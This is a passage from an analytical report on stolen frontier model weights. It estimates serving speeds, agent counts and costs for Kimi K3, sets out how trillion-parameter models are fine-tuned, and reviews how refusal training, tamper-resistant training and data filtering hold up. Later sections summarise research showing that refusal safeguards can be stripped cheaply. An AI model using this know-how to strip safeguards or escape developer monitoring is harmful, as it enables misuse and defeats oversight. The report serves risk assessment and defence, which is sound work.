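|---|---|
| Fewer separate steps and less copying of data | 19.9 |
| Kernels from Nvidia, or written with its engineers | 10.3 |
| Faster exchange of data between chips | 27.6 |
| Running steps at the same time instead of in turn | 10.4 |

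The gains add up to 68 tokens a second. LMSYS doesn't give a starting speed, but subtracting the gains from the final 113 puts it at roughly 45. This is only an estimate, because the team reset its baseline partway through. By this estimate, tuning made K3 about 2.5 times as fast, and drafting brought it to about nine times its starting speed.

The untuned system would have been fast enough for one user, since even 45 tokens a second is faster than anyone reads. Skipping the tuning would only slow down a thief running a few agents, but one running thousands would need more than twice as many chips.

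But LMSYS began with a good engine and help from Moonshot and Nvidia, so others could do worse than 45. DeepSeek V4 Pro managed only one or two tokens a second on AMD chips when much of it ran on general code. K3 is also slow on older Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* lists 70 tokens a second per H200, compared with between 2,982 and 11,814 per GB300, depending on how fast each user's answer has to arrive. The H200 figure is the same at every speed, so it probably comes from a single measurement. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes the H200's poor performance partly to K3's size, but more to a lack of tuned kernels. That is plausible because H200s ran K2 well, but confirming it would require testing a tuned version.

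Much of this skill is freely available to anyone who runs a public model. Openzeka got its 101 tokens a second by following published instructions. Umans had no advance briefing from Moonshot, yet its K3 system passed tests of tool use within a day, and the B300 pair was ready for customers two days after the release. Umans gives much of the credit to the vLLM and SGLang teams, but it was also experienced, already processing a trillion tokens a week. A thief with a closed model could reuse general methods, such as batching and routing by history, but could reuse the kernels only where the stolen design matched a public one.

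### How many agents a cluster could run

The number of agents a chip can serve depends on what counts as an agent. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* defines a demanding kind that works through programming tasks without a break. Its prompts average about 27,000 tokens, and it waits about a second for a typical tool, such as a program that runs tests. Nvidia reports that on this benchmark, with DeepSeek V4 Pro, one GB300 in a 72-chip system supported 57.5 agents and one H200 supported 1.4. Three-quarters of requests got at least 30 tokens a second.

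LMSYS's test of K3 was harder because it used real programming sessions that often exceeded 100,000 tokens. Eight GB300s ran 48 sessions, or six per chip, at an average of about 11 tokens a second per session. This was possible only because the engine divided the cache among the chips. When every chip kept a full copy, output collapsed at 16 sessions.

The table multiplies these rates by the number of chips. It assumes that a stolen model is about as demanding as V4 Pro or K3, that a large cluster runs many separate copies, and that the thief has enough work to keep every agent busy.

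| Starting point | Agents per chip | 8 chips | 64 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro on GB300s, well tuned | 57.5 | 460 | 3,680 | 575,000 |
| K3 on GB300s, long sessions | 6 | 48 | 384 | 60,000 |
| V4 Pro on H200s | 1.4 | 11 | 90 | 14,000 |
| K3 on B200s, Umans's first system | 0.125 | Model does not fit | 8 | 1,250 |

The top figure for eight chips is too high, because Nvidia's rate depends on fast links between 72 chips. The lowest row is too low for a large cluster, since anyone with 10,000 chips could afford engineers to improve on a first attempt. The second row is probably the best guide for a competent team with modern chips and a model like K3. It gives dozens of agents on one server and tens of thousands on 10,000 chips.

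### How much each purpose needs

Many harmful uses need very little computing power. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates the computing power needed for several campaigns modelled on real ones. The phishing case is based on a 2015 fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti more than $46 million, and assumes 2,500 to 25,000 messages of 100 to 500 tokens over 15 to 30 days. The disinformation case is based on a network of automated accounts that posted about the Brexit referendum, and assumes 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens over the same period.

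At the top of those ranges, the phishing campaign needs 12.5 million tokens in 15 days, or about 10 tokens a second, and the Brexit campaign needs about 8 a second. Puri raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for extra work such as researching the victims, and one B300 server could still keep up. If K3 also generated 10,000 reasoning tokens for each of the 25,000 phishing messages, the server would finish in under two days at the total speed Openzeka measured.

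A thief would hardly need K3 for this, though. Puri assumed models of 2 to 30 billion parameters and found that ten V100s, a chip from 2017, would exceed the upper estimate of the computing power needed for every campaign. He calculated only the computing load, and acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models this small could carry out the campaigns. If small public models are nearly good enough, a stolen frontier model adds little to mass-produced fraud. It would add more to tasks that small models can't do, and a few copies may be enough for those. Puri gives the example of an attacker using AI to design a pathogen, which might take very little computing power.

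Puri accepts that scale matters for mass surveillance. If a state wanted K3 to read 2,500 tokens a day from each of 100 million people, it would have to process 250 billion tokens a day. At SGLang's best reading speed, that would take about 640 GB200s, not counting the chips needed to generate output. The state could avoid needing most of those 640 chips by using a small model to select messages for closer analysis.

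| Purpose | Assumed volume | Modern accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| A few difficult harmful tasks | Up to 48 agents | 8 |
| Phishing campaign, as Puri assumes | 12.5 million tokens in 15 days | Part of one 8-chip server |
| Hacking 100 targets, one agent each | 100 agents | About 17 |
| Small commercial service | A trillion tokens a week | About 270 |
| Reading the messages of 100 million people | 250 billion tokens a day | About 640 |
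| Automated AI research on a national scale | 60,000 agents | About 10,000 |

These sizes are rough. The three rows that count agents use the K3 rate of six agents per chip. The commercial row uses Umans's weekly traffic for all its models and assumes that most of the tokens are repeated input, as in agent work. The last row assumes that a state could find useful work for that many agents.

### Whether a thief could compete on price

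Banerjee thinks that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. He allows an exception for a stolen, unreleased model that offers better value than anything on sale, but he expects that its developer would then release its own best model and win on price.

Costs for K3 suggest that scale matters less than he thinks. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* compares chips doing agent work at 50 tokens a second per user. In August 2026, a million tokens cost $0.08 on 72-chip GB300 systems, $0.10 on B300s and $0.26 on AMD's MI355X. An operator with ordinary eight-chip B300 servers therefore paid only about 25% more per token than one with the largest systems. These costs are far lower than the cost of a million newly written tokens because they count input as well as output, and Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) note in *AgentX* that more than 95% of the input in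 this benchmark came from the cache.

The price of the chips matters much more. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* bases its costs on what a very large company pays to own the chips, which it puts at $2.31 an hour for a GB300. Amazon's on-demand price for a B300 works out at $17.80 an hour. A thief who rented at that price would pay about $0.81 per million tokens instead of $0.10, and more if the chips sat idle for part of the day. Running K3 on H200s without tuned software raises the cost to $4.85 per million tokens.

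Umans charges $15 per million output tokens and $0.30 per million cached input tokens, its cheapest rate. A thief who owned modern chips and kept them busy could undercut those prices and still make money. If poor tuning made the system 2.5 times less efficient, the cost would be about $0.25 per million tokens, still below the cached rate. The thief also has no training costs to recover, whereas OpenAI's prices have to help pay for the next model.

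Banerjee is therefore probably right about Russia, but mainly because Russia would struggle to get enough modern chips. His argument is weaker for a thief who already owns a few hundred of them. It also assumes that customers choose on price, but some would pay extra for a frontier model whose seller doesn't monitor them or close their accounts.

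## Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model

A thief who can run a stolen model may also want to change it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new data, for example to make it better at one kind of programming or to undo its refusal training. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, and it takes far more hardware than running the model. A method called LoRA needs less hardware because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones.

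### Where the memory goes

Training a model needs more memory than running it, which only requires the chips to hold the weights and the current conversations. In training, the software runs the model on an example, measures the error in the output, and works backwards through the layers to calculate a gradient for every weight, which shows how a small change in that weight would change the error. The optimizer then adjusts the weights. The most common optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. It usually also keeps a more precise copy of the weight, because many adjustments are too small to register in a 16-bit number.

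| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | Total for Kimi K2 (1.04 trillion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 | 2.1 TB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 2.1 TB |
| Precise copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 | 4.2 TB |
| Two running averages, 32-bit | 8 | 8.3 TB |
| All of these | 16 | 16.6 TB |

This arithmetic fits the practical minimum of 288 A100 chips, with 80 gigabytes each, that Jiang (2026) gives for a version of K2 in *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale*. Jiang is a researcher at Aalto University and at Mind Lab, a Chinese start-up. The 256 chips that do the training have 20.5 terabytes between them, which leaves about 15 gigabytes per chip for the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. The other 32 chips hold a second 16-bit copy of the model, which writes the answers that the first copy learns from. Jiang assumes texts of only about 4,000 tokens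 and keeps everything in the chips' own memory.

Keeping some of the data in the servers' ordinary memory reduces the number of chips needed. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes how the company Applied Compute does this for Kimi K3. The 16-bit weights stay on the chips, while the precise copies and the running averages sit in ordinary memory. Applied Compute also stores the averages in 16 bits, which brings a saved training checkpoint down to about 10 bytes per parameter. The checkpoint is still 28 terabytes, and writing it to a shared file system at the usual speed would take 75 to 90 minutes.

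Small inefficiencies waste a lot of hardware at this size. K3's unusual activation function takes only a few lines of ordinary code, but with about 100,000 tokens on each chip, that code made the training software keep more than 100 gigabytes of intermediate results per chip. A custom version cut that by about 90 gigabytes. Together with a change in how the software moves gradients to ordinary memory, this reduced the number of chips needed for each training copy by about 40%. Applied Compute, which sells the service, doesn't publish how many chips it uses.

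### LoRA

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, replaces a grid of weights W with

W + BA

where W stays frozen and training changes only B and A. If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. B starts out as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes it.

One of the grids in a K3 expert has 3,072 × 3,584 weights, or about 11 million. At rank 32, B has 3,072 × 32 weights and A has 32 × 3,584, a total of 212,992, or 1.9% as many as the full grid. At 16 bytes per trained weight, full fine-tuning would need 176 megabytes for this grid. LoRA needs 3.4 megabytes for B and A, plus about 6 megabytes for the frozen W in K3's 4-bit format.

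LoRA saves much less computation than memory. The chips still run the entire model forwards and pass the error back through every layer. They skip only computing the gradients of the frozen weights, which is about a third of the work in full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to using the method with a public toolkit, puts LoRA's computing load at about 67% of full fine-tuning's.

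LoRA also seems to work about as well as full fine-tuning for many purposes. According to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at small ranks, because this kind of training puts little new information into the weights. Baseten (2025) trained models on up to 30,000 examples of clinical note-taking and found that rank 8 and above kept up with full fine-tuning, while ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind. Both companies sell training services. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave the weights with very different mathematical structure, so equal scores on one test don't guarantee equal behaviour elsewhere.

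### Kimi K2 on 64 chips

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the tokens in the better answers more likely. Mind Lab trained Kimi K2 this way with LoRA in December 2025, two months after the lab was founded. Cheng reports in *Mind Lab puts continual learning to the test with Macaron-V1* that Mind Lab has a little over 30 employees and was thought to be the only team in China to have made this method work at a trillion parameters.

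*MinT* (2026), Mind Lab's own write-up, reports that the run used 64 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The task was countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The only published result for K2 is its reward curve on this puzzle, with no score on a broader test and no fully fine-tuned K2 for comparison. The run shows that the whole cycle of writing, grading and updating worked on a model of this size, but it is weak evidence for the claim Cheng relays that the results came close to those of full fine-tuning.

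Cheng also relays that the run used about 10% of the usual GPU resources. Its 64 chips are 22% of Jiang's minimum of 288, so the 10% presumably refers to a larger set-up.

Mind Lab has better evidence from smaller models. It trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model using 32 chips for training and 16 for generating answers. The model's score peaked at 96.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics exam for strong high-school students. Mind Lab later added four LoRA adapters (sets of extra weights) to the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. Each adapter has about a billion parameters and specializes in one kind of work, such as coding. In benchmarks Mind Lab published, this combination had the best result in six of twelve tests.

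### Twelve hours on Kimi K3

The largest well-documented run is on Kimi K3. On the day the weights came out, LMSYS published a reinforcement-learning run with LoRA on 64 GB300s. The training program used 16-bit numbers, while the serving engine generated answers using K3's published 4-bit weights plus the adapter. The two programs shared the same chips but took turns running, because together they would have needed about 380 gigabytes on each chip, more than it has. After each step, the training program sent the engine only the new adapter, which avoided copying or recompressing 2.8 trillion weights.

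The model trained on mathematics problems, with 64 answers per step. Over 60 steps and 12 hours, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 43.3% (13 of 30 problems) to 76.7% (23 of 30), and it was still rising when time ran out.

The computing cost was small. Running 64 chips for 12 hours uses 768 chip-hours, which would cost about $13,700 at Amazon's rental price for B300s. A very large company that owns its chips would pay about $1,800, based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of hourly costs for such a company. A professional with RAND's $10,000 budget could nearly afford to rent the hardware for one such run. Neither cost estimate includes the engineers' time or the failed attempts that usually come before a successful run.

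The jump in the score is much weaker evidence of new abilities. LMSYS cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens, both in training and in the exam, and counted a correct solution that ran past the limit as a miss. In vLLM's launch-day tests, K3's low scores also came more often from truncated answers than from wrong ones. So a good part of the gain probably came from learning to finish sooner. The exam also has only 30 problems, and LMSYS reports just one run.

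Many researchers think that reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a model has already learned. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) describes the skills of coding agents as capabilities that later training "elicits" from a pre-trained model. If this is right, a stolen frontier model is a much better starting point than a weak one, however well the thief trains it. Feng and Bertoncini report a similar result from practice, in which 50 steps in under a day brought K3 to the same performance on a difficult coding task that a model with about 300 billion parameters had reached after several days.

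### When training and serving disagree

Reinforcement learning on a mixture-of-experts model poses a particular problem because it uses two programs whose results differ slightly. A serving engine generates the answers because it is fast, and a separate program, such as Nvidia's Megatron, does the training. Both use the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round along the way.

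The numerical difference between the serving engine and the training program usually stays small in a dense model, but a router can make it large. In Jiang's example, the serving engine scores expert 7 at 0.501 and expert 9 at 0.499, so it picks expert 7. The training program gets 0.498 and 0.502 for the same token and picks expert 9. Training then adjusts expert 9 based on an answer that expert 7 helped produce.

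*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 2,048 mathematics problems in a serving engine, then ran the same answers through the model in Megatron. About 10% of the routing decisions differed between the two, and 94% of the tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

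The training method makes this worse. It scales the update for each token by a ratio:

probability of the token in the model being trained ÷ its probability when the model wrote it

If the two programs compute different probabilities for the same token, this ratio is wrong before the model has learned anything, and the errors can compound. In one of the runs that collapsed, the two programs' probabilities eventually differed by more than a factor of two for one token in ten.

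Cheng reports that Mind Lab first tried correcting the ratio and capping the correction. Jiang points out that this changes the size of the update but still sends it to the wrong expert. Rollout Routing Replay, a method from Ma and colleagues, fixes the routing. The serving engine records which experts it picked for every token in every layer, and the training program uses those experts instead of choosing again. The training program still calculates each expert's weight, so the router can keep learning.

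Replay halved the average disagreement between the two programs, bringing it almost to the level of a dense model. In the main mathematics experiments, four of the six runs without replay collapsed, and none of the six with it did. The other two runs without replay used different corrections, so replay isn't the only way to keep training stable, but it gave the best scores.

Ma and colleagues found that replay made training only 3.45% slower. *Relax* (2026) reports a 32% slowdown for a model of the same size in the same public toolkit, veRL, and 1.9% in a new system that moves the routing records in the background. The slowdown evidently depends on how well replay is implemented.

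Replay doesn't remove every mismatch. GLM-5's attention picks which earlier tokens to read, and tiny differences can change that selection too. Mind Lab has no replay for these choices and ignores tokens on which the two programs differ too much. *PR2* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still treats unstable routing as an open problem, partly because a model's choice of experts can change drastically from one update to the next.

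### Faults that don't stop the program

Mind Lab's own version of replay failed at first because of two numbering mistakes. vLLM counted all of the model's layers, while Megatron counted only those with experts. K2 has one layer without experts, so the two counts didn't match. vLLM also keeps spare copies of busy experts, and it recorded the copy's number instead of the expert's. Either mistake made training use completely wrong experts. Both were easy to fix once found.

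Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* is a candid account of trying to teach GLM-5.2 to play a level of Super Mario Bros., using LoRA over 4-bit weights. The weights took up 110 gigabytes per chip, twice what they should have, because Nvidia's software stored a second compressed copy to speed up the backward pass. Patronus AI removed the copy and accepted slower training.

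Then the model played well in the first round but produced incoherent text in the second. The optimizer had made its high-precision copy of the adapter before the trained adapter loaded, so its first step overwrote the adapter with zeros. A one-line code change fixed this. A separate bug loaded the same block of experts on every group of chips.

The hardest problem to diagnose was in the learning itself. The reward climbed, then dropped and stayed constant. The training method compares each of 16 attempts with their average, and the model had begun to produce 16 identical attempts, so there was nothing left to learn from. Patronus AI stopped the collapse by removing a term it had added that was meant to encourage variety.

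The engineers found most of this on cut-down copies with 5 or 10 layers, because the full model took 90 minutes to load. Training produced clear gains on the 5-layer copy, but Patronus AI describes the full model's progress as flat, and its best player got about 77% of the way through the level.

Full fine-tuning can also go wrong. When SGLang loads K3, it multiplies two sets of weights together and stores the product for reuse. Training changed the weights but not the stored product, which silently corrupted K3's answers until Feng and Bertoncini's team noticed.

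A careful team builds checks for such faults before it starts. LMSYS scored the same fixed text with both programs at every step to confirm that the engine was using the new adapter. A thief can copy these checks, but knowing where to look for faults still comes mostly from experience.

### Supervised fine-tuning is much easier

In supervised fine-tuning, the thief writes or collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers. This uses only the training program, so the mismatch with a serving engine can't disrupt learning. Supervised fine-tuning also has no reward that could collapse. At Patronus AI, the memory fault affected this stage too, but once the model fit in memory, supervised training went smoothly at every size. On the 5-layer copy, training worked almost equally well with 4-bit and 16-bit weights.

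| | Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA | Reinforcement learning with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Thousands to tens of thousands of good answers | From one task to about 100,000, plus an automatic way to score answers |
| Software | A training program | A training program, a serving engine and code that keeps them in step |
| Chips for a 744-billion-parameter model | 8 B200s | 16 B200s |
| Time for one run | Hours | Half a day to several days |
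| People | One engineer with a working recipe | A few specialists |

The chip counts come from Patronus AI. The staffing estimates are rough because none of these teams reports how many engineers it used or how long they worked.

Fine-tuning K2 with LoRA on Baseten's 30,000 examples would take an estimated four hours on eight B200s running at a tenth of their theoretical speed, and renting them would cost under $500. The time is calculated from the amount of arithmetic required. The examples had about 6,000 tokens each, or 180 million in all, and LoRA takes roughly four arithmetic operations per token for each of K2's roughly 32 billion active parameters.

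In reinforcement learning, generating answers takes much of the time. Training Ma and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model took about eight minutes per step, or a full day for 180 steps. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* reports steps of under five minutes for the much larger GLM-5 on long software tasks, using 28 servers with H200 chips. Renting those servers at AWS's price would cost up to $150 per step.

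The training data can be harder to get than the chips. Answers to mathematics problems and programming tasks are easy to grade automatically. A thief who wanted to make a model better at planning an attack or designing a toxin would have no easy way to grade its answers, and would have to rely on supervised examples from someone who already knows good answers.

### Toolkits and services

A lot of this work has become routine since December 2025. NVIDIA publishes a recipe that fine-tunes the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 directly from its downloaded files. NVIDIA's *Router Replay* documents the routing fix as an option in another of the company's free toolkits. The option is off by default, and NVIDIA has tested it only with Megatron and vLLM. Prime Intellect and LMSYS have released their training software, and Patronus AI has published its repairs.

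The hardware requirement has also fallen. xyzlabs's *Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models* reports that a group called SphereLab ran reinforcement learning on trillion-parameter models with a single server of eight B200s. This is plausible because the 4-bit weights of such a model fill only about a third of the server's memory.

With managed services such as Thinking Machines' Tinker, Mind Lab's MinT and Applied Compute, customers supply data and a way to score answers, and the company handles the chips, software and failures. These services train models that the company already hosts. A thief would have to hand over the stolen weights and persuade the company to load them, so a thief who wants to keep the theft secret can't use this option, even though it is the easiest. But a thief can run the toolkits on any machine they control, and Mind Lab has published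 its server software too.

But a toolkit works only with model designs that its programmers have prepared for. Cheng reports that Thinking Machines' software suits the standard design of DeepSeek-V3 and is hard to adapt to GLM, though this comes from an article about Mind Lab, a competitor of Thinking Machines. For K3, LMSYS's partners had to add the model's new parts to the training program, as they had already done for the serving engine. A thief with an unfamiliar model would also have to adapt both programs. PyTorch can derive the backward pass automatically from plain code, so anyone who has correctly reconstructed the model can produce a slow version. But plain code can use up a chip's memory very quickly, as with K3's activation function.

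## What happens to the safeguards, and what removing them costs

A thief who can fine-tune a stolen model can also train it to stop refusing requests. How much work that takes depends on where the developer put the safeguards, because only some of them are in the weights.

| Safeguard | Where it is | What theft does to it | What a thief needs to get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, monitoring and account controls | The developer's servers | Leaves it behind | Nothing |
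| Refusal training | The weights | Nothing | A little further training by someone who knows how |
| Tamper-resistant training | The weights | Nothing | Usually somewhat more training |
| Filtering of the training data | A gap in what the model knows | Nothing | The missing knowledge, from another source |

### Safeguards outside the weights

Some developers publish filters along with an open-weight model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has the model can trivially switch these filters off. A thief who takes only the weights of a closed model has no filters to switch off.

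Closed developers seem to depend heavily on these outer safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published in July 2026 by the British and American government institutes that test AI models, compares K3 with leading American closed models. The American models' system-level safeguards were off for the tests so that the models would refuse less. In a simulated attack on a company network, the most capable of them completed 28.5 of 32 steps on average. Any refusal training in their weights evidently did little to hold them back. Unless the developers had supplied specially prepared versions, a stolen copy would behave in much the same way, and a thief who wanted it for hacking might not have to remove anything.

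A stolen closed model could have weaker protection in its weights than a published one. The publisher of an open-weight model knows that strangers will alter it and can prepare for that. A developer that keeps its weights private can instead rely on classifiers that monitor each conversation, an option described in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that stolen weights would pose similar risks to published ones, but potentially without any of the mitigations.

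### The price of removing refusal training

Refusal training mostly changes how a model behaves rather than what it knows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites a description of safety training as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain. Removing the wrapper doesn't require teaching the model anything, which helps explain why the reported costs are so low.

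Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, describes several cases of safeguard removal in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026). In 2023, researchers spent less than $200 to cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1%. Others have stripped the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of their release. Researchers have also shown targeted removal on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, though Hadley gives no price. Computing was probably not the main expense, since even a fairly large LoRA fine-tuning run on K2 should cost under $500 in rented chips.

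The widest systematic test covers much smaller models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of alteration on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra defences. They scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests, and counted only versions that lost no more than 10% of their score on a general knowledge test. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one of the alterations.

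There is also evidence that removal is harder than these results suggest. CTC Sentinel reports that the difficulty rises with model size, that the outcome at frontier scale is uncertain, and that stripped models can perform measurably worse than the originals. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their 10% limit, some of the altered models answered almost anything but may no longer have been capable enough to give much practical help.

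These findings are compatible, because getting a model to stop refusing takes little effort, while keeping it as capable as before takes more care. OpenAI's researchers managed both with gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, cutting refusals to nearly zero while its scores on general tests held up. But they had some of the best training software in the world and knew the model well. It is less clear how well a thief would do with a much larger, unfamiliar model. Shortly before K3's release, Hadley wrote that nobody outside Moonshot could say how its safeguards would hold up.

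Refusal training also fails without any deliberate attack. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken it, so a thief who trained a stolen model for some other purpose might find it refused less. And many models refuse unreliably to begin with. Hadley's organisation put harmful requests to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Only 57% were full refusals, and about a third gave real help. Two of the models, whose safeguards other people had already removed, complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

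### Cheap for an expert, but not easy for everyone

A price of $200 covers the computer time for a successful run, but not the failed runs or the years the person spent learning to tell a good result from a damaged one. Hossain and colleagues had software try 40 configurations for every pairing of model and alteration. Trying that many is easy with a model that fits on one chip, but with a trillion-parameter model each attempt ties up a whole server, and the training software can fail without reporting an error, as Patronus AI found with GLM-5.2.

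Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort the people who might misuse a published model by skill:

- Ordinary users run whatever they can download.
- Skilled developers can fine-tune a model that fits on one server.
- Professional teams can retrain a model fully and build agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to a developer's.

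In their framework, Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes the GLM models, expect the risk from the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning such models takes so much hardware and expertise. Z.AI has an interest in how people judge open releases, but this judgement fits the evidence from people who have fine-tuned models of this size.

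Once one professional team has stripped a model's safeguards and published the result, ordinary users can download it without any special skill. This already happens routinely with smaller models. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

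Sites such as Hugging Face can delete altered copies. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant obstacle for casual users, but it doesn't stop determined ones, who can find a copy elsewhere or keep their own.

Even with the file, most people could not run a trillion-parameter model at a useful speed, but they could use a copy stripped of its safeguards if someone else ran it for them. Hadley describes a hosted service in a permissive country, open to anyone with an account, and calls the size of such a model "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property".

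Someone who steals the weights for private use has good reasons not to share an altered copy, since publishing it would reveal the theft and give away the advantage. The skill needed to alter the model therefore protects the public until the thief sells access, publishes the file or loses control of it.

### Willingness and ability

The danger from a model that no longer refuses is limited by its abilities. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack software in the tests by UK AISI and CAISI, but it completed an average of only 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in a browser component, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

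Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous ability more in larger models. Removing refusal training would therefore add the most dangerous ability to the best closed models, if they refuse at all once they are off the developer's servers.

OpenAI measured willingness and ability together before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They took the attacker's role and used OpenAI's best internal training methods to alter the 120-billion-parameter version, aiming to make one model as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

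The biology model improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become better at using a web browser. On OpenAI's four in-house tests, it scored one point above o3, then one of the company's strongest closed models, on one test and below o3 on the other three. On tests by the outside group SecureBio, it did about as well as o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, and cited the new model's results in its decision to release gpt-oss.

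The hacking model barely improved. The original had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it planned poorly and used tools clumsily, and the extra training did little to fix that. Without hints, it solved none of the simulated networks.

The true worst case is higher than the study found, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had left out of the original training. OpenAI also had a stake in the result, since it wanted to release the model, but it published enough of the findings for others to judge.

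The study is reassuring about gpt-oss because the model was not very capable, not because its safeguards held, so the reassurance does not extend to a stolen frontier model of late 2026. Even K3, which is well behind the best closed models, completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

Few developers seem to have repeated the exercise. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. In July, Hadley knew of no major open-weight developer that had published an attempt to strip the safeguards from its own model. Z.AI let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights that summer, but Tse and colleagues describe those tests only in general terms.

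### Making the weights hard to change

Tamper-resistant training is meant to tie the safeguards so closely to the rest of the model that removing them takes almost as much work as retraining the model. Researchers measure resistance by how many small updates to the weights, called steps, the safeguards survive. Developers of these methods often report thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers attack the same kinds of model, the best ones last only several hundred, according to Casper and colleagues. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

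*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats the figure of several hundred steps. Current defences also largely failed in tests by Hossain and colleagues. Even a successful defence might not help much, because Casper's group estimates that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Training a trillion-parameter model would cost more, but anyone able to train it for a hundred steps already has the machines and software to continue.

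Encrypting the weights so that they run only on authorised chips would be a more direct defence against theft. Researchers have proposed this, but nobody has yet demonstrated it at the scale of a frontier model.

### Leaving the knowledge out

With filtering, the developer removes dangerous material from the training text, so the model never learns it and cannot reveal it even if it stops refusing.

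In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents that might bear on biological weapons. The stricter of two filters removed 8% to 9% of documents. The filtered models did as well as the others on general tests but knew much less about the sensitive topics. They still resisted learning those topics after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand.

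O'Brien's team doubt that 10,000 steps is a large obstacle in itself. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The relatively harmless biology documents they used come from a larger collection of documents and test questions that cost more than $200,000 to make. They suggest that good training material could cost tens of thousands of dollars, and that a dangerous set might take rarer expertise. These requirements could stop a criminal group but are less likely to stop a state with its own weapons scientists.

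Filtering has other limits:

- The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. That person already has the source, so the model may add less.
- Filtering out toxic or generally harmful text does not reliably make a model refuse harmful requests, which depends on behaviour more than on precise knowledge.
- Half-measures may achieve nothing. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on its biology scores.
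- Nobody has published an equally thorough test on a frontier-sized model, which might piece together missing knowledge from harmless text.

The main reviews of 2026 agree that filtering holds up better than any safeguard added after training but is not enough alone. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on the *Deep Ignorance* study. Stephen Casper, one of that study's two lead authors, also led one of the reviews, helped write Bengio's report and gave feedback on the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI.

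Most frontier developers do at least some basic filtering of training data, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, so a stolen model would probably have some gaps. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that developers who mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they had removed or how well it had worked. They also suggest that a closed developer could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. A thief who took only the weights would then get a model that had never learned the material.

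Filtering is harder for hacking than for biology, because people who defend software need much of the same knowledge as those who attack it. Casper and colleagues still list this overlap as an open problem. A developer that sells a model for programming has little reason to remove that knowledge, so a thief who wants a hacking tool would probably find the knowledge intact.

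## How much of the engineering AI can do

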